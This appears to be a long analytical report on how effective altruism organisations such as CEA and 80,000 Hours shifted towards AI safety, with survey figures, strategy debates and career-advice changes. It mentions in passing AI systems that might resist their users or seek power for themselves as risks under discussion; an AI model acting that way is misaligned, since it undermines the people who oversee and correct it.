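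The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) kept the EA Global name because the event was a trial. It also doubted that many people outside EA thought of catastrophic risks as a single field. A conference on AI safety alone looked more likely to attract outsiders, but CEA's events staff were not AI experts and would have needed a partner.

The head of another EA community-building organisation called the decision "quite corrosive" to a broad movement and thought CEA should leave such events to others. An animal advocate wanted CEA to go much further, describing EA Global as three or four barely related conferences in one building, where conversations between people from different causes often ended once they had named their causes. The advocate thought smaller specialised events would be cheaper and more useful.

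The conference drew 820 people. Of the 184 who responded to the EA Global team's survey, 37 per cent rated the event more valuable than an ordinary EA Global and 9 per cent less valuable. Some complained that AI had crowded out the other risks. About 90 per cent thought they would probably have come without the special theme.

The theme seems to have pleased people who were coming anyway but attracted few others, though a couple of people with long careers said they came because of it. The survey could not include anyone who stayed away because of the theme.

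Some attendees made useful contacts for AI policy. For example, a law professor met a state legislator, and they began working together on a bill about liability for harm caused by AI. But CEA dropped the theme in 2025, because most of the 2024 attendees would have come without it. CEA had also by then adopted a general policy against organising around one cause, which was the other reason for the decision.

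### Principles first

Zachary Robinson, a former Open Philanthropy researcher, started full-time as CEA's chief executive in February 2024. That August, *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024) set out four principles that he thought defined the movement. People in EA should care how many others they help, look for the truth instead of defending their own ideas, help those in most need wherever they are, and accept that limited time and money force choices. CEA would promote these principles "rather than becoming an AI org" (Robinson and Howie, 2025, *Stewardship*).

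Robinson's first reason was that some people want to do good before they have chosen a problem, and recruiters for a single cause might never reach them. He also thought a community with shared principles could change its priorities as the world changed. A community devoted only to AI safety would be less able to address questions such as how to govern society after AGI or whether digital minds can suffer. Finally, people working on different causes could learn from one another. AI safety advocates, for example, had asked animal advocates for advice on persuading companies to adopt voluntary standards.

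His own career illustrates the first reason. A friend had spent years trying to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but Robinson thought the subject was "a delusion of privileged tech bros". He changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people in EA who shared his values, many of them vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor. An AI safety group would probably have failed to recruit him, but his is only one case, and he acknowledged that other people find a specific cause more appealing than abstract principles.

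He did not claim that his approach was much better than building separate fields, and thought both should exist. He also accepted that a shared community has drawbacks, since a scandal in AI safety can damage the reputation of animal advocates who had nothing to do with it.

The policy changed less than its name might suggest. CEA continued to support local groups whose members favoured different causes. Its introductory course still spent three weeks on global health and animals, then three on longtermism, AI and the idea that this century could be the most important in history.

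Conference programmes were also weighted towards existential risk. A third of main-stage content at the 2023 EA Globals concerned no particular cause. Existential risk accounted for 64 per cent of the rest, global health for 21 per cent and animal welfare for 15 per cent, which made existential risk about 43 per cent of all main-stage content. For EA Global London in 2024, CEA expected about half the content, and most of the attendees, to focus on AI and other catastrophic risks. These figures include pandemics and nuclear war, so AI's own share was smaller.

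Robinson expected AI safety to keep the largest share, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far. Funding was one constraint, since he thought it would probably be wrong to spend the Open Philanthropy team's grants on a conference purely about animal welfare. Deference to senior people was another influence, and he saw that it could reinforce itself. CEA could cite a survey of EA leaders as a reason to emphasise existential risk, then invite more people who worked on it to the next leaders' meeting.

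Some commenters found the principles too vague to predict what CEA would do. Others objected to Robinson's description of the community as CEA's "team, not its customers". Oliver Habryka, who had helped to found EA Global, argued that CEA's power came from people seeing it as EA's representative, so it had some responsibility to them in return. Robinson's position gives CEA more freedom to resist popular opinion, but leaves members with little say over how much CEA focuses on AI.

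### Who gets in

EA Global is selective, while EAGx conferences are meant for a broader audience. Admission to both depends on how well applicants understand EA's principles and act on them. CEA accepts people working on unusual causes if they can explain why their work matters. In 2023, it tried letting selected advisers admit people directly. One application now covers every EA Global in a given year.

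Late in 2024 CEA said it had adjusted its admission standard to accept people with skills the community lacked, even if they were not yet deeply involved in EA. It later credited its growth in 2025 to the move to New York and more email advertising, and said it had not changed the standard to achieve that growth. By 2026 Solar, who leads the EA Global team, was telling anyone "working on or seriously exploring a high-impact problem" to apply. Someone who cares about AI safety but knows little about EA probably has a better chance of admission than in 2022.

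### Conferences only for AI

CEA kept running AI events when it adopted the principles-first policy. It had started an invitation-only Summit on Existential Security in 2023, and had asked about 25 people to recommend guests who were less well known outside their own networks, according to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*. Attendance rose from 168 that year to 213 in 2024. In *The CEA Events Team is hiring for three program lead positions* (April 2025), CEA advertised for someone to lead a larger set of AI events. It now has a separate AI Events team.

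Other AI conferences have no EA label. *Past Events*, on FAR.AI's website, lists an Alignment Workshop in Singapore, a London conference on controlling AI systems that might resist their users, and a policy conference in Washington, all in spring 2025. FAR.AI timed the Singapore workshop to coincide with ICLR, a major machine learning conference, so researchers could attend both on one trip. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* reports that more than 200 researchers, policymakers and people from industry attended another Alignment Workshop in London in March 2026.

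These events give specialists a place to discuss research that they might once have discussed at EA Global. Attendance at EA Global still rose in the same year, and people who work on AI still go there to meet others outside their speciality. Eight members of an MIT research group went to the London conference in 2026 and met funders, AI forecasters, and staff from the World Bank and the British government's AI institute, according to MIT FutureTech (2026).

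### Growth in 2025 and 2026

CEA made growth a low priority in 2024. It cut spending by 24 per cent, hired more than 20 people and prepared to expand. For 2025 it aimed to increase the number of people at each level of involvement in its programmes by 7.5 to 10 per cent, and achieved 20 to 25 per cent.

| Level of involvement | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 |
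| Starting to act on EA principles | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| In a high-impact job | About 2,250 | About 2,700 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because most of it consists of people who viewed at least three pages of a website. The last row depends on public LinkedIn profiles, and CEA does not claim to have caused all those careers. Some of the growth in the second row came from a job board that CEA took over in January 2025. The conference figures are stronger evidence because attending takes a weekend and often a plane ticket. Use of the EA Forum hardly changed after falling for two years.

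CEA's core staff grew from 42 to 66, partly through transfers from related organisations, while spending on its existing work rose only 0.4 per cent. CEA had less success in improving EA's reputation. It wanted seven communications staff by the end of 2025 but had three, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). For 2026 it set a lower growth target of 10 to 15 per cent, to prepare for faster expansion from 2027.

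### Did members move towards AI?

The EA Survey asks people in the movement how much priority each cause should get. In 2015 global health and poverty was well ahead of every other cause. AI has risen steadily since then, and Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, based on about 1,850 responses, found the two tied. Around 70 per cent of respondents called each a top or near-top priority, though more chose "top priority" for AI (35 per cent) than for global health (30 per cent). Animal welfare had also risen, so AI did not gain at the expense of every other cause.

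Some of this change came from people changing their minds. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 42 per cent of respondents had switched causes since joining EA. Of those who switched, 57 per cent had left global poverty, and 54 per cent, or about 23 per cent of all respondents, had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. The survey would have missed people who disliked the movement's direction and left.

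The more recent rise is harder to explain. The 2024 sample was much smaller than the 2022 *EA Survey*, in which about 3,000 people rated causes, and may have contained different kinds of people. Highly engaged respondents rate AI higher than others do, so if less engaged people stopped answering, AI's average would have risen without anyone changing their mind. Newcomers who joined because of AI would also have raised the average.

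Growth in the number of longtermists probably doesn't explain the turn to AI safety, since agreement with longtermism fell very slightly between 2022 and 2024. Longtermists still give AI a higher priority than other members do, but many people now expect AI to cause serious problems within their lifetimes.

Members' priorities were more evenly split among causes than CEA's conference programmes were. In a 2024 survey, respondents said on average that EA should give 35 per cent of its resources to longtermist causes, including catastrophic risks, 37 per cent to causes that help people now, and 24 per cent to animals. Even highly engaged members gave longtermist causes only 39 per cent. Robinson said CEA should not copy such splits, because some members have thought harder than others about which causes matter most.

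### MacAskill's proposal

According to *A reflection on EA Global London*, more than 400 people filled the closing session of the 2025 conference, where William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse discussed EA's relationship to AI safety. That October, MacAskill (2025) wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that AI safety could seem to be displacing EA, and gave the example of AI safety groups replacing EA groups on campuses.

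That is only partly true of the campuses. At the universities that CEA supports most, the number of people completing introductory EA courses rose from 113 in 2024 to 235 in 2025, though some of the increase may have come from adding groups. CEA also revived the Stanford EA group, whose organisers had split off an AI group in 2022, so an AI safety club evidently doesn't have to replace an EA group permanently.

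EA has lost most of its control over AI safety training. Organisations such as BlueDot, MATS and Kairos (which CEA created) now run most of it. But at CEA's own conferences, which still carry the EA name, AI became the largest part of the programme.

MacAskill had noticed two common reactions to AI safety's growth. Some people thought EA had done its job and could fade away, and others wanted it to return to global health, animal welfare and charitable giving. He proposed that EA instead help society through the arrival of AGI, including by working on problems that AI safety groups usually leave out, such as the use of AI to seize political power, AI-driven persuasion, the welfare and rights of AI systems, and the governance of space.

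He suggested giving such neglected subjects at least 30 per cent of EA courses. About half of EA's online public debate would concern the transition to AGI. At first, perhaps 15 per cent of people in EA would work mainly on the newer causes, and later 30 per cent or more. Work on poverty, animals, pandemics and AI safety would continue, partly because AGI might take longer than he expected.

MacAskill's main reason was that AI safety no longer needed EA's help as much as these other problems did. It had MATS and other fellowships, and some employers offered new researchers about $1 million a year, including shares. Hardly anyone was training people to prevent an AI-assisted coup. He also thought that EA had run short of new ideas, and that these subjects would attract ambitious people who had stopped joining its debates.

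The new fields have few organisations or jobs, and MacAskill admitted that most interested people would have to do something else and move later. An organiser had objected to campus AI safety clubs on much the same grounds in 2022. MacAskill argued that AI risk and biosecurity had been in a similar position in about 2014. That is encouraging, but it does not show that every new field will grow as they did.

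He expected that people who thought an AI takeover was very likely would object that nothing else mattered much. He replied that several people who worried about takeover more than he did also supported work on the other problems. One reader liked the new mission but disagreed that EA needed a constant supply of new ideas, since much useful work is not intellectually exciting.

MacAskill's proposal also challenged CEA's strategy. He supported the principles-first approach but worried that people used it to defend an unchanged list of causes. He thought improving EA's culture had become more valuable than increasing its membership, because recruits take years to become useful and AGI might arrive first. He also said a "PR mentality" since FTX had made EA's public discussion dull. A former CEA employee went further in 2026, arguing that FTX had damaged trust as well as the brand, and that CEA's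 pursuit of growth was making it harder for EA to live up to its principles.

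## Why did 80,000 Hours narrow its advice to advanced AI?

In March 2025, seven months after CEA decided to keep serving all of EA's causes, 80,000 Hours chose to focus its new work on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It would keep its older material on other problems online.

80,000 Hours announced on the EA Forum on 20 March that it would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI and spend less time on EA community building. It accepted that this would leave other causes more neglected, and invited people to start new services, such as one for careers in nuclear security. It would judge work by how much it helped AI go better, so an article on pandemics could still qualify if AI made pandemics more likely. 80,000 Hours also kept its plan to publish its general career guide as a book, because the text was nearly finished and would bring in new readers.

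The Forum post called AGI by 2030 "plausible". *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, the version on 80,000 Hours' website, gave the same date until early 2026, when 80,000 Hours changed it to "within the next decade". It explained in a footnote that it still found AGI by 2030 plausible but thought it more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035. It gave neither period a probability above one half.

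### What changed in each programme

In a comment on the announcement by 80,000 Hours (2025), its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, set out tentative plans for each programme.

| Programme | Before | Plan in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Website | Articles on many problems, with AI ranked first | New articles only on subjects relevant to making AI go well |
| Podcast | About 40 per cent of main episodes on AI over two years | About 80 per cent |
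| Job board | Jobs in several causes | A higher standard for jobs unrelated to AI, and less staff time spent finding them |
| Advising | Priority for people interested in its top problems, especially AI | Nearly the same, with a higher standard for people not mainly interested in AI |
| Headhunting | Mostly AI jobs, because staff were few | No change |
| Video | A new programme | Mostly AI |

The podcast was the only programme with a target share for AI content. Luisa Rodriguez, of the podcast team, said only about 12 of its 38 main episodes in 2024 had dealt with AI and its possible effects on society. She thought this was too few given how urgent the team believed the problem was. She had loved making episodes on global health and insect welfare, and was sad there would be fewer of them.

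The website changed more gradually. New visitors would still start with the career guide, which teaches how to compare problems before recommending any. But the web team added a section on AI and stopped writing about other causes. It published articles on three dangers besides AI systems that seek power for themselves: people using AI to seize control of a country, people using it to cause a catastrophe, and humanity slowly losing influence as AI takes over more decisions.

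The job board kept listing posts in global health, animal welfare and climate change. For these it would rely more on outside evaluators such as GiveWell, which recommends charities. Bowerman expected worse coverage in fields without a good evaluator.

### How large a break was it?

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. Its advisers already favoured people who wanted to work on AI, and its headhunters recruited mainly for AI jobs. Arden Koehler, who leads the web team, saw the change as a continuation, because 80,000 Hours had long given existential risks more weight than the EA community did.

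People outside the organisation had noticed this too. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run the University of Chicago's EA group, wrote that the group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to apply for a call with 80,000 Hours. Some organisers had become uncomfortable with this before the announcement, because they presented the calls as advice on all EA careers but knew how much the advisers favoured AI.

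The change made little difference to people who already wanted to work on AI safety, but a much larger one to people who wanted to work on factory farming or malaria. They could still read the old articles, but nobody at 80,000 Hours would be keeping up with which jobs in those fields were worth taking. Career advice goes out of date, so the old material that 80,000 Hours promised to keep online will become less useful each year. The organization had also shown signs of moving the other way. One commenter, who worked on AI full-time, pointed out that it had recently given factory farming and war between great powers more prominence in its list of problems.

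### The argument

The reasoning in the announcement comes down to five premises.

1. AI companies may develop AGI soon.
2. AGI could lead to human extinction, or leave people unable to shape their own future.
3. Few people are working to prevent this.
4. More people could still make a difference, because governments and companies have not yet settled the laws and norms for AI.
5. 80,000 Hours will do more good by concentrating on this problem than by dividing its staff among many.

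To support the premise that AGI may come soon, 80,000 Hours cited the forecasting website Metaculus, an analysis of the limits on AI growth by the research group Epoch, the views of people inside AI companies, and a report on the arguments for and against short timelines. Metaculus was the weakest of these sources. The commenter David Mathers objected that a system could meet the site's definition of AGI by passing some tests of coding and general knowledge, assembling a complicated model car, and imitating a person. Such a system would not have to do a job for weeks or learn new tasks as fast as people do.

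Bowerman agreed that the forecast was a "mediocre proxy", but he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved. According to his colleague Cody Fenwick, the Metaculus date had moved from about 2057 to 2030 in three years. Internally, 80,000 Hours staff used a Google DeepMind definition of AGI as AI that performs at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

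The argument requires that the risks from AI be serious enough to outrank everything else. The commenter who worked on AI full-time doubted that they are unless one accepts longtermism, and perhaps also what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh a near-certain smaller one. The commenter thought a central EA organisation should give some weight to causes that do not depend on fanaticism. Koehler replied that the chance of catastrophe is high enough to make AI the priority without fanaticism, though one may have to care somewhat about future beings. The key question is therefore how likely catastrophe is. If the chance is several per cent within a few decades, taking it seriously does not require fanaticism.

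In its current strategy, 80,000 Hours (2026) argues that these risks are neglected because a few thousand people work on them, compared with millions on conventional social issues. It also gives a more cautious date for advanced AI, expecting systems that can do most economically valuable intellectual work "likely by 2040" and potentially much sooner. It says it chose conservative timelines so that the page would not go out of date.

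The premise about concentrating matters most to the argument, although timelines got most of the attention. The other four premises show at most that AI is the most pressing problem, and 80,000 Hours had believed that for nine years while still advising people on other causes. Several critics believed it too, including the commenter who worried about fanaticism, who thought AI was probably the most pressing problem but still wanted 80,000 Hours to cover several. Short timelines matter mainly because they make concentration more urgent, since an organisation with only a few years has less time to build something new.

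80,000 Hours argued for concentrating on AI because its writers and researchers could not yet cover AI safety well, and every article about another cause took time from one about AI. This argument is convincing for the website and the podcast, but less so for the job board, where 80,000 Hours itself said that listing other jobs hardly interfered with finding AI jobs. One supporter added that staff work better when an organisation's public mission matches what they care about most, and that a clear focus on AI would help 80,000 Hours hire experts.

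### Objections and replies

Many commenters feared that 80,000 Hours would stop bringing people into EA. Romain Barbe had found EA through 80,000 Hours while looking for ways to do good with his career, and he was fairly sure he would have skipped a website about AI or existential risk. He later translated the career guide into French and gave the largest share of his 2024 donations to AI. His case suggests general advice can recruit people for AI safety who would not respond to a direct appeal.

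Bowerman replied that his organisation existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into EA. Chana Messinger, the head of video, conceded that the change was "definitely a hit" to recruitment but thought it was worthwhile. Koehler agreed that the audience might shrink, but hoped that urgency would attract others, including older people the earlier message had not reached. She also thought people no longer found AI risk so abstract.

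Nobody in the exchange could estimate how many people 80,000 Hours would lose or gain, but the number at stake was large. In the 2024 EA Survey, 59 per cent of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, more than named anything else.

The loss was more immediate for student groups. Birnbaum expected his group to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours and did not know where to send them instead. Staff suggested offering a choice of advisers, including Probably Good, which covers several causes, and Animal Advocacy Careers. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, thought the new arrangement was an improvement because students could now see where the advice was likely to lead. He was right about that, but students had still lost the broader service.

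Some people complained that 80,000 Hours had consulted nobody. One university group member wrote that the announcement came without warning and left other organisations no time to prepare. Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, found it odd that a small staff's views should settle a question that would affect the whole movement, though he did not want a public vote. He also thought the decision moved away from the idea of EA as a question and towards an answer that 80,000 Hours had chosen for everyone.

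Staff replied that they had published the strategy so that others could judge it and plan around it. Messinger, who had only recently joined, said that 80,000 Hours had been discussing the change for more than a year. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board, had talked to "lots of people" about how it should adapt. So the claim that nobody was consulted is too strong. But 80,000 Hours does not seem to have asked the community in public, and giving a few months' notice would have done it little harm. Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, wanted general career advice to exist but said CEA lacked the staff to provide it. He hoped Probably Good would do so, and it had just announced that it was restarting its advising.

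One complaint was that 80,000 Hours had declared the search for the best way to do good finished. Koehler later replied that organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate outcome on the way to doing good. A malaria charity does this too, but unlike 80,000 Hours, it does not usually advise people who have yet to choose a cause.

Several commenters asked why 80,000 Hours had not created a separate brand for AI and kept its own name for general advice. Rockwell, whose objection received the most votes, liked the new direction but wanted at least a small version of the old service to continue. Over 13 years, the name had gained trust and good search rankings that a new organisation could not quickly match. Koehler said her team was considering a second website, perhaps called "10,000 Hours", but was leaning towards changing the existing one. A new site would take time to build and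 to attract readers, and she thought 80,000 Hours should tell its existing audience what it believed was most important.

Another commenter asked whether someone else could take over the work on other causes. Fenwick answered that 80,000 Hours had considered this and might do some version of it later. But he said the new strategy continued the direction 80,000 Hours had been taking for many years, so the organization had no part with a separate focus that it could hand over.

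The commenter Jakob Lohmar argued that EA needed an organisation giving career advice across causes, and that 80,000 Hours was the best candidate. Another commenter, Jason, replied that one could say the same about advice on AI. The choice therefore depended on which gap others could fill more easily. 80,000 Hours had experienced staff who could advise on AI immediately, which favoured Jason's argument. But its reputation for general advice was harder to replace than he allowed, and some later evidence supports Lohmar. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours launched a YouTube channel about AI under a new name, AI in Context. By September it had more than 150,000 subscribers, over three times as many as the main 80,000 Hours channel. So a new AI brand with the right staff and money could find an audience within months, at least on video.

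The last objection concerned what would happen if AGI did not come soon. One commenter wanted 80,000 Hours to commit in advance to returning to several causes if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated amount or AI systems failed to reach a stated benchmark by 2030. This would reassure people working on other causes that the change was reversible. No staff member had replied by mid-April.

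80,000 Hours made a weaker promise in the announcement itself. It would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course, but it planned to identify signs that the strategy was failing. These might include new information about the likely course of AI or evidence that the new strategy was doing less good than expected. It also planned to review its goals after 2025. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours adds that it would change its work if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem, but it sets no dates or thresholds, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has kept the promise.

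80,000 Hours has already revised its expected date for advanced AI once without changing its focus. That was reasonable, because a delay from 2030 to 2035 makes the risks only slightly less serious. But such a delay weakens the case against a separate brand, which depended partly on there being too little time to build one.

Koehler accepted that slow AI progress would damage the organisation's reputation. She said slow progress would probably reduce its impact but be better for the world, and that she would still be glad to have stated the organisation's uncertain views openly.

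A few critics thought the change did not go far enough. Geoffrey Miller argued that nobody knew how to make AGI safe and that 80,000 Hours should campaign to stop it. He thought the organization had already done harm by encouraging young people in EA to join AI companies. Koehler said research on how to pause AI development would fit the new strategy, but she was less pessimistic than Miller about AGI and more pessimistic about persuading the world to stop.

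### Separation from Effective Ventures

80,000 Hours separated from its parent charity, Effective Ventures, on 1 April 2025, less than two weeks after announcing its new strategy. It had announced its plan to separate in December 2023, so the new strategy cannot have caused the separation. It expected to gain legal, financial and reputational independence.

80,000 Hours became two British organisations. A registered charity receives donations and owns the intellectual property, while a non-profit company runs the programmes. Under the summary by 80,000 Hours (2025), a staff member explained that some of its work, such as advising someone considering a job at a for-profit company, falls outside what the charity regulator regards as clearly charitable. Donations to the company alone would have been taxed less favourably. The charity therefore pays only for work that is clearly charitable.

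FTX's collapse affected 80,000 Hours less directly, by disrupting its leadership. Howie Lempel, the organisation's chief executive, left to run Effective Ventures in Britain during the aftermath and decided in October 2023 not to return. Bowerman took over in January 2024. In its review of the period, 80,000 Hours (2025) said the interim arrangements had made ambitious long-term plans harder, and that the stability since then had allowed it to develop its new focus. The collapse may therefore have delayed the change of focus.

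### Results so far

The same review covers 2023 to mid-2025, so it includes only a few months of the new strategy. 80,000 Hours warned that the review's short format made it more positive than it would otherwise have been. Staff felt more energetic after the shift, and teams had changed their priorities.

Video had the most striking results. The first long video on AI in Context, a 34-minute account of how very powerful AI might arrive, had 5.1 million views by the time of the review. Largely because of video, people had already spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' material in 2025 as in all of 2024. But an hour watching YouTube may be worth less than an hour with an adviser, and 80,000 Hours suspected that even people who followed its podcast on YouTube were less engaged than those who listened elsewhere.

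| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors, full-time equivalent | 24 | 37 |
| Costs | $6.7 million | $10.4 million |
| Hours spent on its material | 446,000 | 579,000 |
| Applications for advice | 5,663 | 9,444 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,317 |

These figures describe the organisation before the change. Costs grew faster than the audience, so each hour people spent on its material cost about $18, up from about $15. Applications for advice rose by two-thirds while the number of calls fell slightly, so advisers could already be selective.

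80,000 Hours also found that its advertising had brought in too few promising people for the money. It had spent $4.8 million on paid marketing in two and a half years, and planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million. Its *Half-year update* reported fewer website visits in late 2025 and attributed the drop to this cut. The cut is probably the main reason, but the website also narrowed its subject that year, and the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

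Placements are closer to what 80,000 Hours wants to achieve. It knew of 142 people who had found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, and it learned of about 181 more placements by surveying 91 organisations. Employers also reported more weak applicants than before. The board still lists jobs in other causes, so not all of these people went into AI.

The headhunting service, which sends employers lists of candidates, carried out 491 searches between 2023 and mid-2025. 80,000 Hours knew of 24 placements that these searches had influenced, or about one for every 20 searches. It then had AI draft the lists, which cut staff time per search from several hours to as little as five minutes. By early 2026 it was having staff do more of the work again, because a few excellent searches for leading organisations seemed more valuable than many good ones.

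The service has continued to grow. *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* (De Santis, 2026) reports that the service ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one recent quarter and has helped place more than 40 people since 2025. About half of the people employers eventually hired had never been in its database of 16,000 candidates.

80,000 Hours had 50 staff by early 2026 and was still hiring. Its career guide, due out from Penguin Random House that May, had two new chapters on AI, one on its effects on jobs and one on why it is the most pressing issue. The organisation still considers itself part of EA, though it aims to reach a much wider audience.

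None of these results tests the premise about concentrating on AI. 80,000 Hours has published no estimate of how many people would have entered AI safety if it had kept advising on several causes, or how many stayed out of other fields because it stopped. Its growth shows that a large audience wants material about AI. Judging whether the change did more good than harm would require comparing that audience with the people who now leave the website without finding what they came for.

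## Should AI safety be built under the EA name?

In 2023, people in EA debated whether to keep working on AI safety but stop presenting it as part of EA. They argued mostly on the EA Forum between June and October, when AI risk was suddenly in the news and FTX had recently embarrassed the movement. Several of them worked at the organisations that would have to carry out any change. In 2025, 80,000 Hours took the opposite approach, keeping its name but changing its focus.

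### Four arrangements

One option was to keep AI safety inside EA, where much of it had grown up. A commenter defended this in response to *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a 2023 essay by an organiser who was leaving Columbia's EA group. The commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and had come to AI safety through EA's principles. They thought it would be wrong to push the work of people who had come this way outside the movement. EA had worried about AI before most of the world did, and the commenter wanted it to treat this as evidence that its methods worked.

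A looser arrangement was to run separate AI safety and EA groups, often with some of the same organisers. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who had helped set up MIT's AI safety group, argued in June 2023 for moving more resources to AI safety groups, though he did not want EA groups to close. He thought AI safety groups needed organisers who cared strongly about existential risk, and he expected many of them to come from EA.

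Jessica McCurdy, who supported university organisers at CEA, answered him with reasons to hesitate in *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS* (2023). She hoped that within a year or two the 5 to 15 best universities for AI would each have a well-developed AI safety group and also an EA group. People could compare causes in the EA group, and return to it if they changed their minds. Rob Gledhill of CEA largely agreed in *Why EA Community building* (2023), and wanted the two kinds of group to share data and lessons.

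In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* (2023), Tom Barnes suggested more distance between the two. AI safety would grow among machine learning researchers, while EA would grow in other causes and as a general movement. They would become separate fields that overlap, as EA and global health do. One reader pointed out that this overlap is small, since EA spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, compared with nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health. Another reader, Michael Plant, expected AI safety to become independent whatever anyone decided. He compared EA to a university, which still matters after its students graduate because new ones keep arriving.

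In a comment on the Columbia essay in August 2023, William MacAskill also called for AI safety to "have its own movement, separate from EA". He mainly wanted to protect EA. Global health and farm animal welfare had independent movements, but AI safety had few communities outside EA, and he feared that it would end up "eating EA".

None of these writers proposed that EA drop its other causes and become an AI movement, and several were trying to prevent that. When a reader accused Jeyapragasan of putting all of EA's eggs in one basket, another reader replied that Jeyapragasan had only discussed where additional resources should go. The organization 80,000 Hours came closest to such a change later on, but it was deciding only for itself.

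### What MIT's applications show

The most concrete evidence for separation came from MIT, where the AI safety programmes received five times as many applications as the EA ones. Jeyapragasan said the gap was even wider among applicants with relevant training. About two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or had significant research experience took part in the AI programmes, but very few did in the EA ones. He thought the same was true at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, though with somewhat smaller ratios.

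These figures are good evidence that MIT students were more interested in AI safety than in EA. An organiser looking for strong technical students would have done better to advertise AI. But MIT has unusually many students who already like computing, so the ratio at a liberal arts college could be quite different.

The figures do not show how many applicants went on to work in AI safety. Suppose an EA programme gets 20 applicants and an AI programme gets 100. If one in ten of the EA applicants goes on to work in AI safety, the AI programme needs only one in fifty of its applicants to do so to match that total of two. That rate is easy to reach, so the ratio favours AI groups if the only goal is to add people to AI safety. However, the comparison leaves out EA applicants who go into pandemic prevention or animal welfare, and it counts every recruit as equally useful.

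Jeyapragasan was cautious about this himself, because AI safety groups were new and he did not know whether their early success would lead to lasting results. He also suspected that many of the people he expected to do the most good had come to AI only after joining EA, and would not have joined an AI safety group at first.

A few months later he was less sure that the AI label was what got people involved. On a panel at EA Global in Boston, published as *Community building in effective altruism panel discussion*, he said he had been surprised by how many of the AI safety group's most involved members had already been in EA or had joined it afterwards. He had come to think that EA encouraged people to act on their beliefs in a way that was "pretty rare".

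If most of the committed members were drawn to EA's ideas, the extra applicants may have added less to the group than you would expect from their number. But he gave no figures, and people from EA had helped to run the group, so members may have become interested in EA because of their organisers.

### Expertise, motives and reputation

The other arguments for separation concern the organisers rather than application numbers. A student has to understand AI safety to run a group on it well. That puts off organisers who only want to recruit, and the others learn things they can use in a research or policy job. Jeyapragasan thought this made organising more attractive to students who did not want to commit to movement building. An EA organiser, by contrast, has to know a little about many causes and may spend years sending people into jobs that the organiser could not do.

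A technical subject also appeals more to graduate students and professors. Jeyapragasan had found them much more willing to engage with AI safety groups than with groups concerned with EA or existential risk in general. McCurdy agreed that contact with professors could be valuable but worried that a professor who first heard about AI safety from a badly informed undergraduate might think less of the whole field.

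People can want to prevent an AI catastrophe without being altruists in EA's sense. David Manheim, replying to Barnes, said that many AI safety people in EA did not accept its principle of choosing causes impartially and were worried about a threat that might arrive in their own lifetimes. Jeyapragasan thought that a large share of the people working full-time on the risk, perhaps most, were not mainly motivated by impartial concern for others. Both claims support Mukobi's case for reaching students without going through EA.

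Jeyapragasan also saw a weakness in this argument. If one person's career reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million, that is worth about 21 minutes of extra life to someone with 40 years left who cares only about their own survival, and about 8,000 lives to someone who cares equally about all eight billion people alive. A purely selfish recruit who calculated this would choose a different career. In practice, most people are less selfish and calculating than that, and AI safety work can be interesting and well paid. But a recruit who stays because the work is interesting may leave for more interesting work.

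EA's reputation probably got more attention than it deserved. In *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs. EA per se* (2023), Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours listed FTX as a reason to move away from the EA name, but not a strong one. She was not convinced that the public thought as badly of EA as some of its members did. She wanted someone to check applications to EA Global, local groups and 80,000 Hours' advisers before drawing conclusions.

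Her colleague Niel Bowerman was more worried. He saw a risk of shared scandals, which Robinson later acknowledged, and thought that putting so many causes under one name made outsiders think EA ranked its causes above theirs. Koehler accepted that ranking causes provokes people, but thought it was also what made EA interesting.

Jeyapragasan mentioned a more practical benefit, which was that a new name made spending easier to explain. AI safety and EA groups both paid organisers, rented offices and held workshops at large venues, often with money from the same funder. Such spending looks more normal in a technical club than in a group with "altruism" in its name, whose members might be expected to give the money to the poor.

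People looking for AI safety could also miss it under the EA name. At EA Global in London in 2023, David Nash met someone who had finished an AI safety fellowship but had not known that the conference would cover the subject. Another commenter thought it was bad for AI safety if people had to get past "donating 10% and going vegan" to find it.

### What people learn from comparing causes

Koehler made the fullest case for continuing to put substantial resources into EA itself. She thought people find it much harder to question whether their whole field is a good idea when nobody around them is trying to do good in general. In one reply, a researcher whose team worked on several causes attributed this to incentives, saying that staff at a single-cause organisation tend to share its assumptions and can hardly raise money by saying the cause has become less important.

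This matters more for AI safety than for most causes, because the field may have made its own problem worse. Jeyapragasan thought that writing about AI safety and recruiting people to work on it had significantly sped up the development of powerful AI, and had possibly helped that development more than it helped safety. If he was right, the field needs members who are willing to say so. Koehler argued that AI safety groups cut off from EA would hear less from people who doubted that the groups were doing the most good.

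Jeyapragasan had already replied to part of this argument. He argued that people in AI safety still have to compare options, such as technical research, government policy and work inside companies, and decide which risks could be existential. But he admitted that AI safety groups had put less emphasis on careful reasoning than EA groups, and that bringing it up felt "slightly unnatural". MIT's AI safety course had no week on criticisms, which supports his point.

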